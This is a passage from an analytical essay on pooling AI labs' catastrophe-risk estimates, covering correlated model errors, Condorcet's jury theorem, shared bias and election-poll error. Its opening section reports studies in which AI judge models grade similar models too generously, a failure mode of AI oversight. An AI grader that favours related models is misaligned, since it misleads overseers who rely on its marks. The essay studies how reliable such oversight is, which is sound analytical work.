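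Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what happens when similar models grade one another. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For instance, two unrelated models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agreed 75% of the time, their similarity would be (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

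Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation was weaker, between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

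Kim and colleagues found a related pattern, in which AI judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Neither team tested judgments about safety. If the pattern carries over to safety, and each lab grades its models with a closely related model, every lab's results will look somewhat too good. That would be a shared bias, because its direction is predictable.

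The models in both studies are now old. The judges in the study by Goel and colleagues were open-weight models from 2024, and the models Kim and colleagues name, such as Llama 3.1 and 3.2, date from 2024 or earlier. Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so today's graders may share more errors than these did, but this extrapolates across two years of rapid change.

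### Forecasts with known outcomes

Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is the study closest to the labs' task, because the models in it had to state probabilities. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and to a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that the paper does not specify. All the questions had been settled between 2019 and 2025, and each model received a question's title and background without the result. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

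Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Under the effective-number formula, three models with the mean correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). The models had probably seen some of the answers in training, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the mean correlation.

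This measure overstates how far the models' own mistakes are related. Write p for a forecast, o for the outcome, and q for the best probability anyone could have given with the evidence available. Then

p − o = (p − q) + (q − o).

The difference p − q is the forecaster's own mistake. The difference q − o comes from the randomness of the event and is the same for every forecaster. If a 30% event happens, even a perfect forecaster is off by 70 percentage points, and so is every other perfect forecaster. The variance of q − o is q(1 − q). If two forecasters' own mistakes are unrelated and each has variance v, the measured correlation of their errors will still be

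q(1 − q) / [q(1 − q) + v].

Suppose every question has a true probability of 30% and forecasters make unrelated mistakes in estimating it, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If we measure their errors against the outcomes, the correlation between those errors is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.0225), or 0.90, even though their mistakes are unrelated. The problem is worse for rare events. At a true risk of 5%, unrelated mistakes of about 5 percentage points would produce a correlation of 0.95. We would therefore learn almost nothing about ρ by simply correlating the labs' errors measured against outcomes, even with a long record of whether catastrophes happened.

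The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so it includes the randomness of the outcome as well as the forecaster's mistakes. Spiro's published figures allow a rough correction for that randomness. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, so randomness can account for at most about 0.084 of the models' scores, which ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. Allowing for each model's average bias, then subtracting 0.084 from the error variances and covariances, lowers the mean correlation from 0.77 to about 0.53. At that correlation, three models would count as about 1.5 independent ones. The crowd's forecasts were not perfect either, so the correlation of the models' own mistakes probably lies between 0.53 and 0.77.

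The correction also undermines Spiro's comparison with people. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, credited to Mannes and colleagues, and concludes that the models' errors are roughly three to five times as correlated. But human forecasters answering the same 568 questions would have faced the same random outcomes, so a fair comparison would need the correlation between their errors on those questions, which Spiro does not calculate.

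Some of the models' shared error may come from people. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd tended to overestimate the chance of a yes in the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five subject areas and could be chance, but it fits Spiro's suggestion that the models learned these leanings from human writing. If so, a lab that replaced an AI grader with a person might keep some of the same errors. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the crowd. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but movement toward the truth explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

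### Newer models and a failed vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The newer models included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the older ones included Cohere's Command R from August 2024. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%.

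Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for the vote's failure to beat the best model, but weak voters also hold it back. The fifteen models' individual scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%. The vote scored 84.3%, better than eleven of the models, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained by using it. Comparing the vote with what independent voters would achieve is a better test for correlated errors. Fifteen independent voters, each right 75% of the time, would reach the correct answer on at least 98% of questions. The gap between 98% and 84.3% is hard to explain unless many of the models share errors.

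Some of those errors came from flaws in the questions. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models never received, and one asked about a court ruling too recent for their training data. Another had an answer option that gave one percentage in words and a different one in figures. A flawed test can therefore make fifteen different models fail together, much as Irregular's scenario affected four labs.

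The researchers also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with four options per question, at least one of fifteen models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show that in theory, pooling models with correlated errors cannot bring the probability of error to zero, even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers. They assume that every model is equally accurate and that each model's chance of error depends partly on a hidden factor common to them all, such as the question's difficulty. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation of the underlying factors is 0.6, their formula puts the lowest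 possible error rate at about 14%, compared with 20% for one model.

### A comparison with human experts

The labs' estimates come from people as well as AI models, so evidence on human experts matters too. *Question the Consensus of Experts*, by Gaba, a decision scientist at the business school INSEAD, reports an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' forecasts of their companies' sales. This matches the figure in the running example but is weak support for it. Gaba attributes the result to "previous research" without naming the study, so readers can't check how many managers or companies it covered. The result also appears to describe the correlation between the forecasts themselves rather than between their errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth.

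Gaba also says that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. By the effective-number formula, this corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.26 to 0.44.

These figures make a correlation close to zero hard to believe, though they don't give an estimate of ρ for the labs. If ρ were 0.3, near the bottom of the range implied by Gaba's remark, five labs would count as 2.3 independent ones. At 0.77, the uncorrected figure from Spiro, they would count as 1.2. The running example uses a ρ of 0.6, which is between these two values, but nothing here suggests it is more accurate than 0.4 or 0.7.

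### Errors the labs do not share

Other evidence suggests that the labs differ in ways pooling could exploit. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, their answers differed 58% of the time. Turkmen and colleagues chose groups of models by how much new information each model added, and these groups did better on all three of their datasets than groups of the most accurate models. On one medical question, a mixed group of four models with an average accuracy of 72% reached the right answer, while a group averaging 81%, made up mostly of GPT models, got it wrong. This is a single example, but it illustrates why a less accurate lab with an unusual method might be worth including in a pool.

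The most direct evidence about the labs themselves comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. Each reported weaknesses in the other's models. If a developer had missed a weakness that its rival found, the two labs would have judged the same model differently, and pooling their judgments could have corrected part of the developer's error.

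The cross-tests can show that some errors are not shared, but they can't show how many are shared. A weakness the developer already knew about is not evidence about the developer's errors, and neither company turned its findings into a probability of catastrophe. More importantly, a problem that both companies' tests miss would not appear in either report. Both companies have also since replaced the models that were tested.

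The correlation probably also varies by type of risk. It is likely higher for hacking ability, where four labs relied on the same contractor and at least one of its scenarios, than for behaviour that each lab examines mainly with its own tests. If so, averaging the five labs' estimates would improve accuracy more for such behaviour than for hacking ability.

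## Does a majority vote among labs escape the problem?

Instead of averaging their risk estimates, the labs could vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk of a step exceeds 1%, and go with the majority. Each lab would then need to judge only whether the risk is above the threshold, and an extreme estimate would count no more than a moderate one.

In the running example, only Lab D puts the risk below 1%, so the labs would correctly vote four to one that the risk exceeds 1%. If the threshold were 3%, they would vote three to two that the risk is below it, although the true risk is 5%. The majority always agrees with the median estimate, here 2.5%, which contains the same correlated noise of −0.8 in log-odds as the other estimates.

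Even so, there is a famous argument that majorities are very reliable. It dates from 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group voting between two answers, only one of which is correct. It assumes that the voters are independent, so learning that one voter is right gives no information about whether the others are. It also assumes that they are competent, meaning that each is right with the same probability p, above one half. The majority of an odd-sized group is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

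The rise towards 100% follows from the law of large numbers. Each vote is like a coin toss that lands on the correct answer with probability p. Over many tosses, the share of correct results settles near p, and because p is above one half, the correct answer almost always wins the majority.

It takes more work to show that every enlargement helps. Suppose two labs join a group to bring its size to n. They can change the result only if the existing group was split by a single vote and both newcomers vote against its majority. They might rescue a wrong majority or overturn a correct one. If q is 1 − p, the net gain is

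K × (pq)^((n − 1)/2) × (p − q),

where K is the number of ways to choose (n − 1)/2 members from n − 2. The gain is positive whenever p is greater than q. If each lab is right 68% of the time, going from three labs to five adds 3 × 0.2176² × 0.36, or 5.1 percentage points, and takes the majority from 75.8% to 80.9%.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of this theorem, because as a group grows, its pooled judgment becomes more reliable but its highest estimate becomes more extreme. Voting therefore looks like a natural remedy for the curse.

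However, the theorem predicts more accuracy than real majorities achieve. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 independent voters were each right only 51% of the time, their majority would err about once in 8 billion decisions. They attribute this implausible result to the independence assumption. They also note that the theorem assumes sincere voting. A lab that voted "safe" because it wanted to release its model would violate that assumption.

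A majority vote can also do worse than its best member when labs differ in competence. Suppose one lab is right 90% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the best lab would do better alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), unequal competence is the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better.

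### Why separate votes can still go wrong together

A secret ballot would stop the labs from copying one another, but it wouldn't make their votes independent, because common causes can influence several votes. Among these causes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking (such as a common method or hypothesis) and shared circumstances, such as heat or noise.

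Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. If the evidence makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will get it wrong. If one adviser is wrong, that is a sign that the evidence may be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. The labs that relied on Irregular were in a similar position.

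One response is to hold the common causes fixed. Among cases with exactly the same evidence, methods and circumstances, voters differ only in private ways, so their errors should be unrelated. Condorcet's conclusions still follow if the voters are independent and competent within every such set of cases.

The difficulty, which the encyclopedia credits to a 2008 paper by Dietrich, is that independence and competence are hard to justify together. If we fix only whether a step is dangerous, the labs may well be right more often than not about dangerous steps in general, and about safe ones, but their votes will still be correlated through the tests they share. If we also fix which tests they ran and whether those tests were flawed, independence becomes believable. But in some of those cases a flawed test will make a dangerous model look safe, and most labs will probably be wrong. The more shared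 causes we fix, the harder it is to believe that the labs are competent in every case.

Adding voters can make a majority vote less accurate, even when each voter is right more than half the time on average. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones, or 74% overall. A majority vote among three voters does very slightly better, but one among 1,001 is right only 63% of the time. As the group grows further, its accuracy falls towards 50%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on difficult problems and has almost no room to improve on easy ones.

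### A ceiling set by the shared evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the assumption that voters are always competent with a weaker one, that competence is more often high than low. For any amount ε, competence must be ½ + ε at least as often as it is ½ − ε. For example, voters must be 70% accurate at least as often as they are 30% accurate. The case with easy and difficult problems fails this test because competence is 49% half the time and never 51%.

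If competence passes this test and the votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, enlarging the group never hurts. But the majority's chance of being right no longer approaches 100%. It approaches

P(competence above ½) + ½ × P(competence exactly ½).

The majority vote of a very large group almost always matches the answer that the shared evidence and other common causes favour, whether or not that answer is correct. When they favour neither answer, each is equally likely to win.

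Suppose the labs share evidence that is helpful 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each lab votes correctly with probability 0.8 when the evidence is helpful and 0.2 when it is misleading, so a single lab is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time on helpful evidence and 5.8% of the time on misleading evidence, or 76.5% overall. The table compares these labs with independent labs that are also right 68% of the time.

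| Number of labs | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, independent labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| 11 | 79.3% | 89.7% |
| Infinitely many | 80% | 100% |

The two columns are close for small groups, so a trial with three labs would hardly reveal the difference. Five labs already achieve about 70% of the improvement that shared evidence allows.

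Better analysis would not raise the ceiling either. If each lab followed the evidence 90% of the time instead of 80%, a single lab would be right 74% of the time and a majority of five 79.5%. A majority of infinitely many labs would still be right only 80% of the time, because labs that read evidence more skilfully are also more likely to reach the wrong answer when it is misleading. The labs can raise the ceiling only by getting evidence that misleads them less often.

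Agreement among the labs' votes can mislead, just as agreement among their estimates can. When five independent labs are each right 68% of the time, a unanimous vote is wrong about 2% of the time. When the labs share evidence as in this example, a unanimous vote is wrong 20% of the time.

### Why the pairwise correlation is not enough

We can work out the variance of an average from the size of the labs' errors and the error correlation between each pair of labs. A majority vote is harder to analyse. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) shows that knowing each juror's competence and the correlation between any two jurors being correct is usually not enough to determine how often the majority is right.

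His clearest case has three jurors who are each right 75% of the time. If they were independent, their majority would be right 84.4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the figure could be anything from 70% to 90%. The two extremes look like this:

| Outcome | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55% | 45% |
| Exactly two right | 15% | 45% |
| Exactly one right | 30% | 0% |
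| None right | 0% | 10% |
| Majority right | 70% | 90% |

Each juror's accuracy and the correlation between each pair are the same in both columns. In the worst case, two mistaken jurors often outvote a correct one, so the group does worse than one juror alone. In the best case, whenever jurors make mistakes, either one is wrong and the other two outvote them, or all three are wrong together.

To get a definite answer, Kaniovski has to assume something about how errors cluster beyond pairs. In one of his two models there is no such clustering, and positive correlation always makes a competent jury less accurate. For three jurors with competence p and correlation c, his formula simplifies to

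majority accuracy − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3c).

Three jurors therefore do worse than one whenever c is above one third. Adding jurors can also reduce accuracy at lower correlations. If each juror is right 60% of the time and c is 0.25, three jurors are right 61.2% of the time, five 59.6% and seven 56.5%.

Kaniovski shows that this harm ends once juries pass a certain size, after which larger juries do better again. By his formula, this turning point comes at no more than about 75 jurors if each is right 60% of the time, and no more than about 12 if each is right 75% of the time. Five labs are below both limits, so neither guarantees that they are past the turning point. In his other model, which uses a different pattern of clustering, correlation has no effect on the accuracy of a simple majority of equally competent jurors.

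The assumptions behind the harmful case may not fit labs. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) repeats the warning that a correlated jury can do worse than one juror when competence is low and correlation is high. But the model without clustering, in which errors never cluster beyond pairs, allows correlations of at most 2/(n − 1) for a jury of n, or 0.5 for five labs. The paper attributes this limit mainly to treating the jurors as interchangeable. That can't fully explain it, because the labs in the shared-evidence example are interchangeable too, and their votes correlate at 0.26 however many labs there are. The assumption about clustering appears to matter more.

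Suppose five labs are each right 68% of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.26. If shared evidence causes the correlation, as in the earlier example, the majority is right 76.5% of the time. In Kaniovski's model without clustering, it is right 67.4% of the time, slightly less often than one lab. The shared-evidence model seems more realistic for AI labs, because a flawed benchmark or a faulty test environment can affect many of them at once. So a vote among five labs is probably more accurate than a single lab of the same quality, but by less than Condorcet's theorem implies.

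Earlier work by Krishna Ladha gives some support to this view. According to Kaniovski, Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a bound that gets tighter as the jury grows. In 1993 Ladha studied interchangeable voters and found that a majority beats a single voter if the voters' competence varies across problems in one of three patterns. Dietrich and Spiekermann extend that result to any pattern in which competence is more often high than low. The shared-evidence example meets their condition but fits none of Ladha's three patterns. Dietrich and Spiekermann also correct one detail of Ladha's result, noting that under two of the three patterns a majority might only equal a single voter, for instance if every voter is always right.

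### When a very large group still succeeds

Correlation doesn't always impose a ceiling. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a very large group can be almost certain to find the right answer even if many of its members' errors are correlated. His theorem covers majority votes, averages, medians and several other rules, and it has three main conditions:

- Each voter's vote must point to the right answer on average, by some minimum margin.
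- The average variance of the votes may grow with the group, but more slowly than the group itself.
- The average covariance between different voters' errors must shrink to zero as the group grows.

The last two conditions make both terms in the variance of the average vote vanish as n grows. In a form that allows for unequal voters, that variance is

(average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance).

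In the shared-evidence example the covariance between any two labs stays the same however many labs vote, so their majority never gets past 80%.

Pivato applies the theorem to social networks. It holds there if people's errors correlate only with those of their direct contacts and the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. Suppose a hundred labs are divided into pairs, each pair shares a contractor, and errors correlate at 0.6 within a pair but not between pairs. When averaged, their estimates would count as 62.5 independent estimates. If errors correlated at 0.6 between all the labs, the estimates would count as 1.7.

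There are only a few leading AI labs, and they don't resemble a large network of loosely connected people. A new lab that joined the vote would probably share benchmarks and methods with all the others. Pivato also describes a relevant 2004 result by Dietrich and List, which shows that if all voters draw on the same few unreliable sources, even a very large group cannot be more reliable than those sources.

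### Voting when the labs lean the same way

Pivato's first condition, that votes point to the right answer on average, would fail if the labs shared a strong optimism. Suppose each lab recognises a truly dangerous step only 40% of the time, and the labs' remaining errors are independent. With five labs, a majority would recognise the danger 31.7% of the time. With eleven labs this falls to 24.7%, and with 101 to about 2%. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse here, so larger groups are more likely to miss the danger.

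A figure of 40% is plausible. With the fivefold bias of the running example, a lab that votes "dangerous" when its estimate is above 1.3% would do so about 40% of the time. Without the bias, it would do so 91% of the time, and a majority of five independent labs would vote "dangerous" more than 99% of the time.

Correlated noise makes the result less extreme. If the labs' errors correlate at 0.6, as in the running example, a majority of five recognises the danger about 38% of the time instead of 31.7%, because their votes tend to move together and the majority behaves more like a single lab. It still does slightly worse than one lab, and adding more labs would lower the figure towards 37%.

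This failure could be hard to spot in the labs' record. Suppose 90% of steps are safe, and each lab recognises a safe step 95% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time, with independent errors. Each lab is then right 89.5% of the time overall, well above one half. A majority of five is right 93.1% of the time, so voting appears to help, but all of the improvement comes from safe steps. The majority misses more of the dangerous steps than a single lab would. For a decision about an irreversible step, accuracy on dangerous steps matters more than overall accuracy.

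The labs could instead treat a step as dangerous if even one of them votes that it is. With independent errors, this rule would catch 92% of dangerous steps, but it would also block 23% of the safe ones. If the errors on dangerous steps had a correlation of 0.6, the share caught would fall to about 71%. The stricter rule offsets the labs' optimism by accepting more false alarms, but it doesn't make any lab better at telling dangerous steps from safe ones.

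Voting does better when the labs' biases are partly independent, the condition Bostrom and colleagues attach to it. Suppose each lab has a 50% chance of being optimistic. An optimistic lab recognises a dangerous step 40% of the time and any other lab recognises it 91% of the time, so a single lab recognises it about 66% of the time on average. If the labs become optimistic independently, a majority of five recognises the danger 77% of the time. If either all of them are optimistic or none are, the majority recognises it 66% of the time, no more often than a single lab.

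## Why can no pooling rule remove a bias that every lab shares?

Neither a majority vote nor an average removes an optimistic bias that every lab shares, and a more sophisticated rule would not either. Any pooling rule uses only the labs' estimates, and those look the same whether the risk is low or the risk is higher and every lab understates it.

### Two worlds with identical estimates

Write lab i's estimate in log-odds as

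xᵢ = θ + b + c + eᵢ,

where θ is the true risk, b the shared bias, c the correlated noise and eᵢ the lab's own idiosyncratic noise. The true risk and the bias enter only through their sum, θ + b. If the true risk were higher by some amount t and the bias lower by the same amount, the sum would not change, and neither would the probability of any particular set of estimates.

In one version of the running example, the true risk is 5% and every lab understates the odds fivefold. In another, the true risk is 1.04% and the labs have no bias. In both, the estimates centre on 1.04% with the same scatter. The two true risks are t = ln 5 = 1.61 apart in log-odds.

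A pooling rule turns a given set of estimates into one answer, a, so a is the same in both worlds. Its distances from θ and θ + t add up to at least t, so at least one of them is t/2 or more. The larger error is smallest when a is halfway between the two truths, here at −3.75, or 2.3%. That answer overstates the odds by a factor of 2.2 if the labs are unbiased and understates them by the same factor if the labs are optimistic. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because the average distances still add up to at least t.

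This argument holds for any number of labs and any amount of noise, even a thousand labs with no noise at all. The worst-case error grows as larger biases become possible. If nobody can exclude a hundredfold understatement of the odds, any pooling rule will be off by a factor of at least ten in one of the two worlds.

Asking the labs about more steps would not help as long as nobody learns the true risks. Suppose the answers about twenty-five steps all share the same downward bias. Unbiased labs would give the same answers if the true risks of those steps were lower.

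The argument assumes that the labs' estimates are equally spread out in both worlds. If labs disagreed more about dangerous steps than about safe ones, a pooling rule could treat wide disagreement as a sign of danger. But the rule's designers would first have to know how disagreement changes with risk, and they could learn that only from steps whose true risks were already known.

### What common rules do with the bias

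Most pooling rules in use give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, so they understate the risk whenever every lab does. In the running example, all five estimates fall below the true 5% about 84% of the time when the labs share the fivefold bias, compared with 20% when they don't.

Four common rules fare as follows:

- The mean of the log-odds centres on 1.04%, because the average of five equal biases is the same bias.
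- The median centres on 1.04% too, because lowering every estimate by 1.61 lowers the middle one by 1.61.
- A weighted mean also centres on 1.04% whenever its weights add up to 1, even if some are negative.
- The most pessimistic estimate, meaning the highest, centres on about 2.1%.

The most pessimistic estimate does better only because it comes from the lab whose idiosyncratic noise is highest, which adds 0.74 in log-odds on average. Taking the highest estimate adds the same 0.74 when the labs have no bias, and the result then centres on 9.9% instead of 5%. The size of this correction depends on how much the labs disagree, not on how biased they are, so it shrinks as they converge. At an error correlation of 0.9, the biased labs' most pessimistic estimate would centre on only 1.5%.

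A rule that multiplied the pooled odds by five would be right on average if the labs understated them fivefold, and five times too high if their estimates were unbiased. Determining which case applies takes outside knowledge about the bias.

Some forecasters instead push a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. They reason that the average is too close to 50% because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. But this lowers any estimate below 50%, so it makes the error larger when the labs are already too optimistic. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns the labs' 1.04% into 0.11%, when the true risk is 5%.

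The adjustment can go wrong even without a bias. In the earlier case, two labs both start from 5% and find unrelated warning signs, so each reports 9.5% and the right combined answer is 17.4%. Multiplying the log-odds of 9.5% by 1.5 gives 3.3%. The labs' evidence had raised their estimates from 5%, so a correction for partial evidence should raise the combined estimate further.

### How little accuracy pooling adds

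The shared fivefold bias adds 1.61² = 2.59 to the mean squared error of an average, no matter how many labs take part. The table gives the root mean squared error in log-odds.

| Labs averaged | No shared bias | Fivefold shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.81 |
| Infinitely many | 0.77 | 1.79 |

Going from one lab to five reduces the error by 18% without the bias, but by less than 5% with it. A single lab that understated the odds fourfold would be more accurate than the average of any number of labs that understated them fivefold.

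The effect on decisions depends on the labs' risk threshold for proceeding. The next table shows how often a step with a true risk of 5% would go ahead if, as before, a lab proceeds at any estimated risk below 1%.

| Who decides | No shared bias | Fivefold shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five may act alone | 15% | 78% |
| One lab, chosen in advance | 5% | 48% |
| The average of the five | 2% | 48% |
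| The average of infinitely many | 2% | 48% |

Pooling still protects against the unilateralist's curse, lowering the chance of a mistaken step from 78% to 48%. Relying on a single lab chosen in advance would lower it just as much. The chance remains near one half because the biased estimates centre so close to the 1% limit.

If the limit were 2%, averaging would make decisions worse. One biased lab would wrongly proceed 75% of the time, compared with 79% for the average of five labs and 80% for the average of infinitely many. The estimates would centre on the wrong side of the limit, so a lab would reach the right decision only when its noise happened to be high enough, and averaging makes that less likely.

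### What disagreement between labs reveals

Subtracting one lab's estimate from another's cancels the true risk, the shared bias and the noise common to both labs. The difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the scatter among the labs measures only σ²(1 − ρ), which is 0.4 in the running example. Adding labs would measure that 0.4 more precisely but would give no information about ρσ² or b.

Very different errors can produce the same scatter among labs' estimates. Suppose five labs' errors are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.63. The scatter, measured as the expected sample variance, is 0.4, and the average of the five estimates has a standard deviation of 0.28. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9, the scatter is still 0.4, but the average has a standard deviation of 1.92, nearly seven times as large. In either case, the labs could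 also share a bias of any size without changing the scatter.

If the labs' estimates differ widely, at least some of them must be far from the truth, which is a good reason for caution, although close agreement wouldn't show that they are accurate.

Closer agreement among the labs doesn't show that their pooled estimate is more accurate. Suppose the five labs adopt a common testing standard that cuts their idiosyncratic variance from 0.4 to 0.1. The typical gap between their estimates halves, but with the fivefold bias, the root mean squared error of their average falls only from 1.81 to 1.79. If the standard also introduced a small error shared by all the labs, raising the correlated variance from 0.6 to anything above 0.66, the pooled estimate would become less accurate even though the labs agreed more closely.

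### Beliefs about the bias

An observer who has some idea of how large the bias could be is better off than the worst case suggests. Bayesian statistics describes how she should combine her prior beliefs, the ones she holds before seeing the estimates, with the estimates themselves. Suppose her prior for the true risk in log-odds is a normal distribution with variance τ², and her prior for the shared bias is a normal distribution with variance s². The labs' average then gives her a reading of the true risk with an error variance of

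v = s² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

and her remaining uncertainty about the risk has variance

1 / (1/τ² + 1/v).

As n grows, v never falls below s² + ρσ², so the remaining uncertainty has a floor that depends on how unsure she is about the bias. Here is that floor, as a standard deviation, when τ is 1, with σ at 1 and ρ at 0.6 as before.

| Labs averaged | Sure there is no bias (s = 0) | Unsure about the bias (s = 1) |
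|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Infinitely many | 0.61 | 0.78 |

In the last column, the first lab's estimate accounts for nearly all of the reduction in her uncertainty. Four more labs reduce it by about 0.02, and infinitely many would reduce it by another 0.01. If s were much larger, even the first lab's estimate would barely reduce her uncertainty.

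The same beliefs determine how she interprets a low answer. Suppose she expected a risk of about 5%, and infinitely many labs average 1.04%, which is 1.61 lower in log-odds. The true risk could be lower than she expected, the labs could be biased low, or their correlated noise could be negative. She divides the 1.61 among these explanations in proportion to their prior variances of 1, 1 and 0.6. She therefore attributes 38% of the gap to the true risk, which lowers her estimate from 5% to about 2.8%. If she had been sure there was no bias, her estimate would have fallen to 1.9%.

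More estimates could not settle whether 2.8% or 1.9% is the better answer. The two figures differ only because of her prior view of the bias, and an observer with a different view could reasonably reach another figure from the same estimates.

### Biases that partly cancel

The impossibility argument covers only the part of the bias that every lab shares. Biases that differ between labs behave more like noise, and averaging reduces them.

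If three of the five labs understate the odds fivefold and two overstate them fivefold, the average log-odds bias is −0.32, compared with −1.61 when all five understate them fivefold, and the pooled risk centres on 3.7%. The median does worse. The three labs that understate the odds are the majority, so the middle estimate is usually one of theirs, and it understates the odds nearly threefold on average. When all the labs are biased in the same direction but by different amounts, the mean's bias is the average of theirs, which is smaller than the worst lab's and larger than the best lab's.

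A constant bias also cancels out when estimates are compared. If the labs understate the odds fivefold for a step with a 5% risk and for another with a 20% risk, their estimates will centre on 1.0% and 4.8%, but the ratio between the two odds will still be correct. Similarly, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues note in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* that a stable bias does not affect the trend in a candidate's support. But it does affect whether the candidate appears to be winning, just as the labs' bias affects whether a step appears to be below a risk limit.

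### Election polls

Polls allow a direct test of shared error, because many organisations estimate the same quantity and the vote count then reveals it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls that ended in the last three weeks of a campaign with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They defined a poll's error as the Republican share of the two-party vote in the poll minus the share in the election.

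The polls' root mean squared error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. Those margins usually account only for random variation in who is sampled. The 95% intervals contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

The researchers then separated the error common to all polls of an election from the error that varied between polls, which they could do only because they knew the election results. Their model gives each election its own shared error, which can change as the vote approaches, and uses all the elections to estimate how large these errors tend to be. The average size of the shared error was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. As a check, they fitted the model to simulated polls with no shared error, and the estimate was only about 0.2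 points.

These figures give a rough estimate of the error correlation, ρ. If the shared errors follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. Senate polls had a root mean squared error of 3.7, so the shared part makes up about half of their mean squared error, which suggests a ρ of around 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for governors and 0.35 for presidents. Averaging an unlimited number of Senate polls would reduce the error only from 3.7 points to about 2.6.

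The shared error that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues call a bias was correlated noise, because across all the elections the polls' errors centred near zero and favoured neither party. They attribute the shared error to pollsters missing the same hard-to-reach people and using similar methods to predict who will vote and to correct for non-response. They recommend that pollsters allow for it by widening their margins of error, using the average size of past errors.

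Polling errors in recent presidential elections look more like a shared bias. In *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 2,800 polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. In the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign, polls overstated Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points at the state level. Every interviewing and sampling method erred in the Democrats' favour, so an average across methods would have too.

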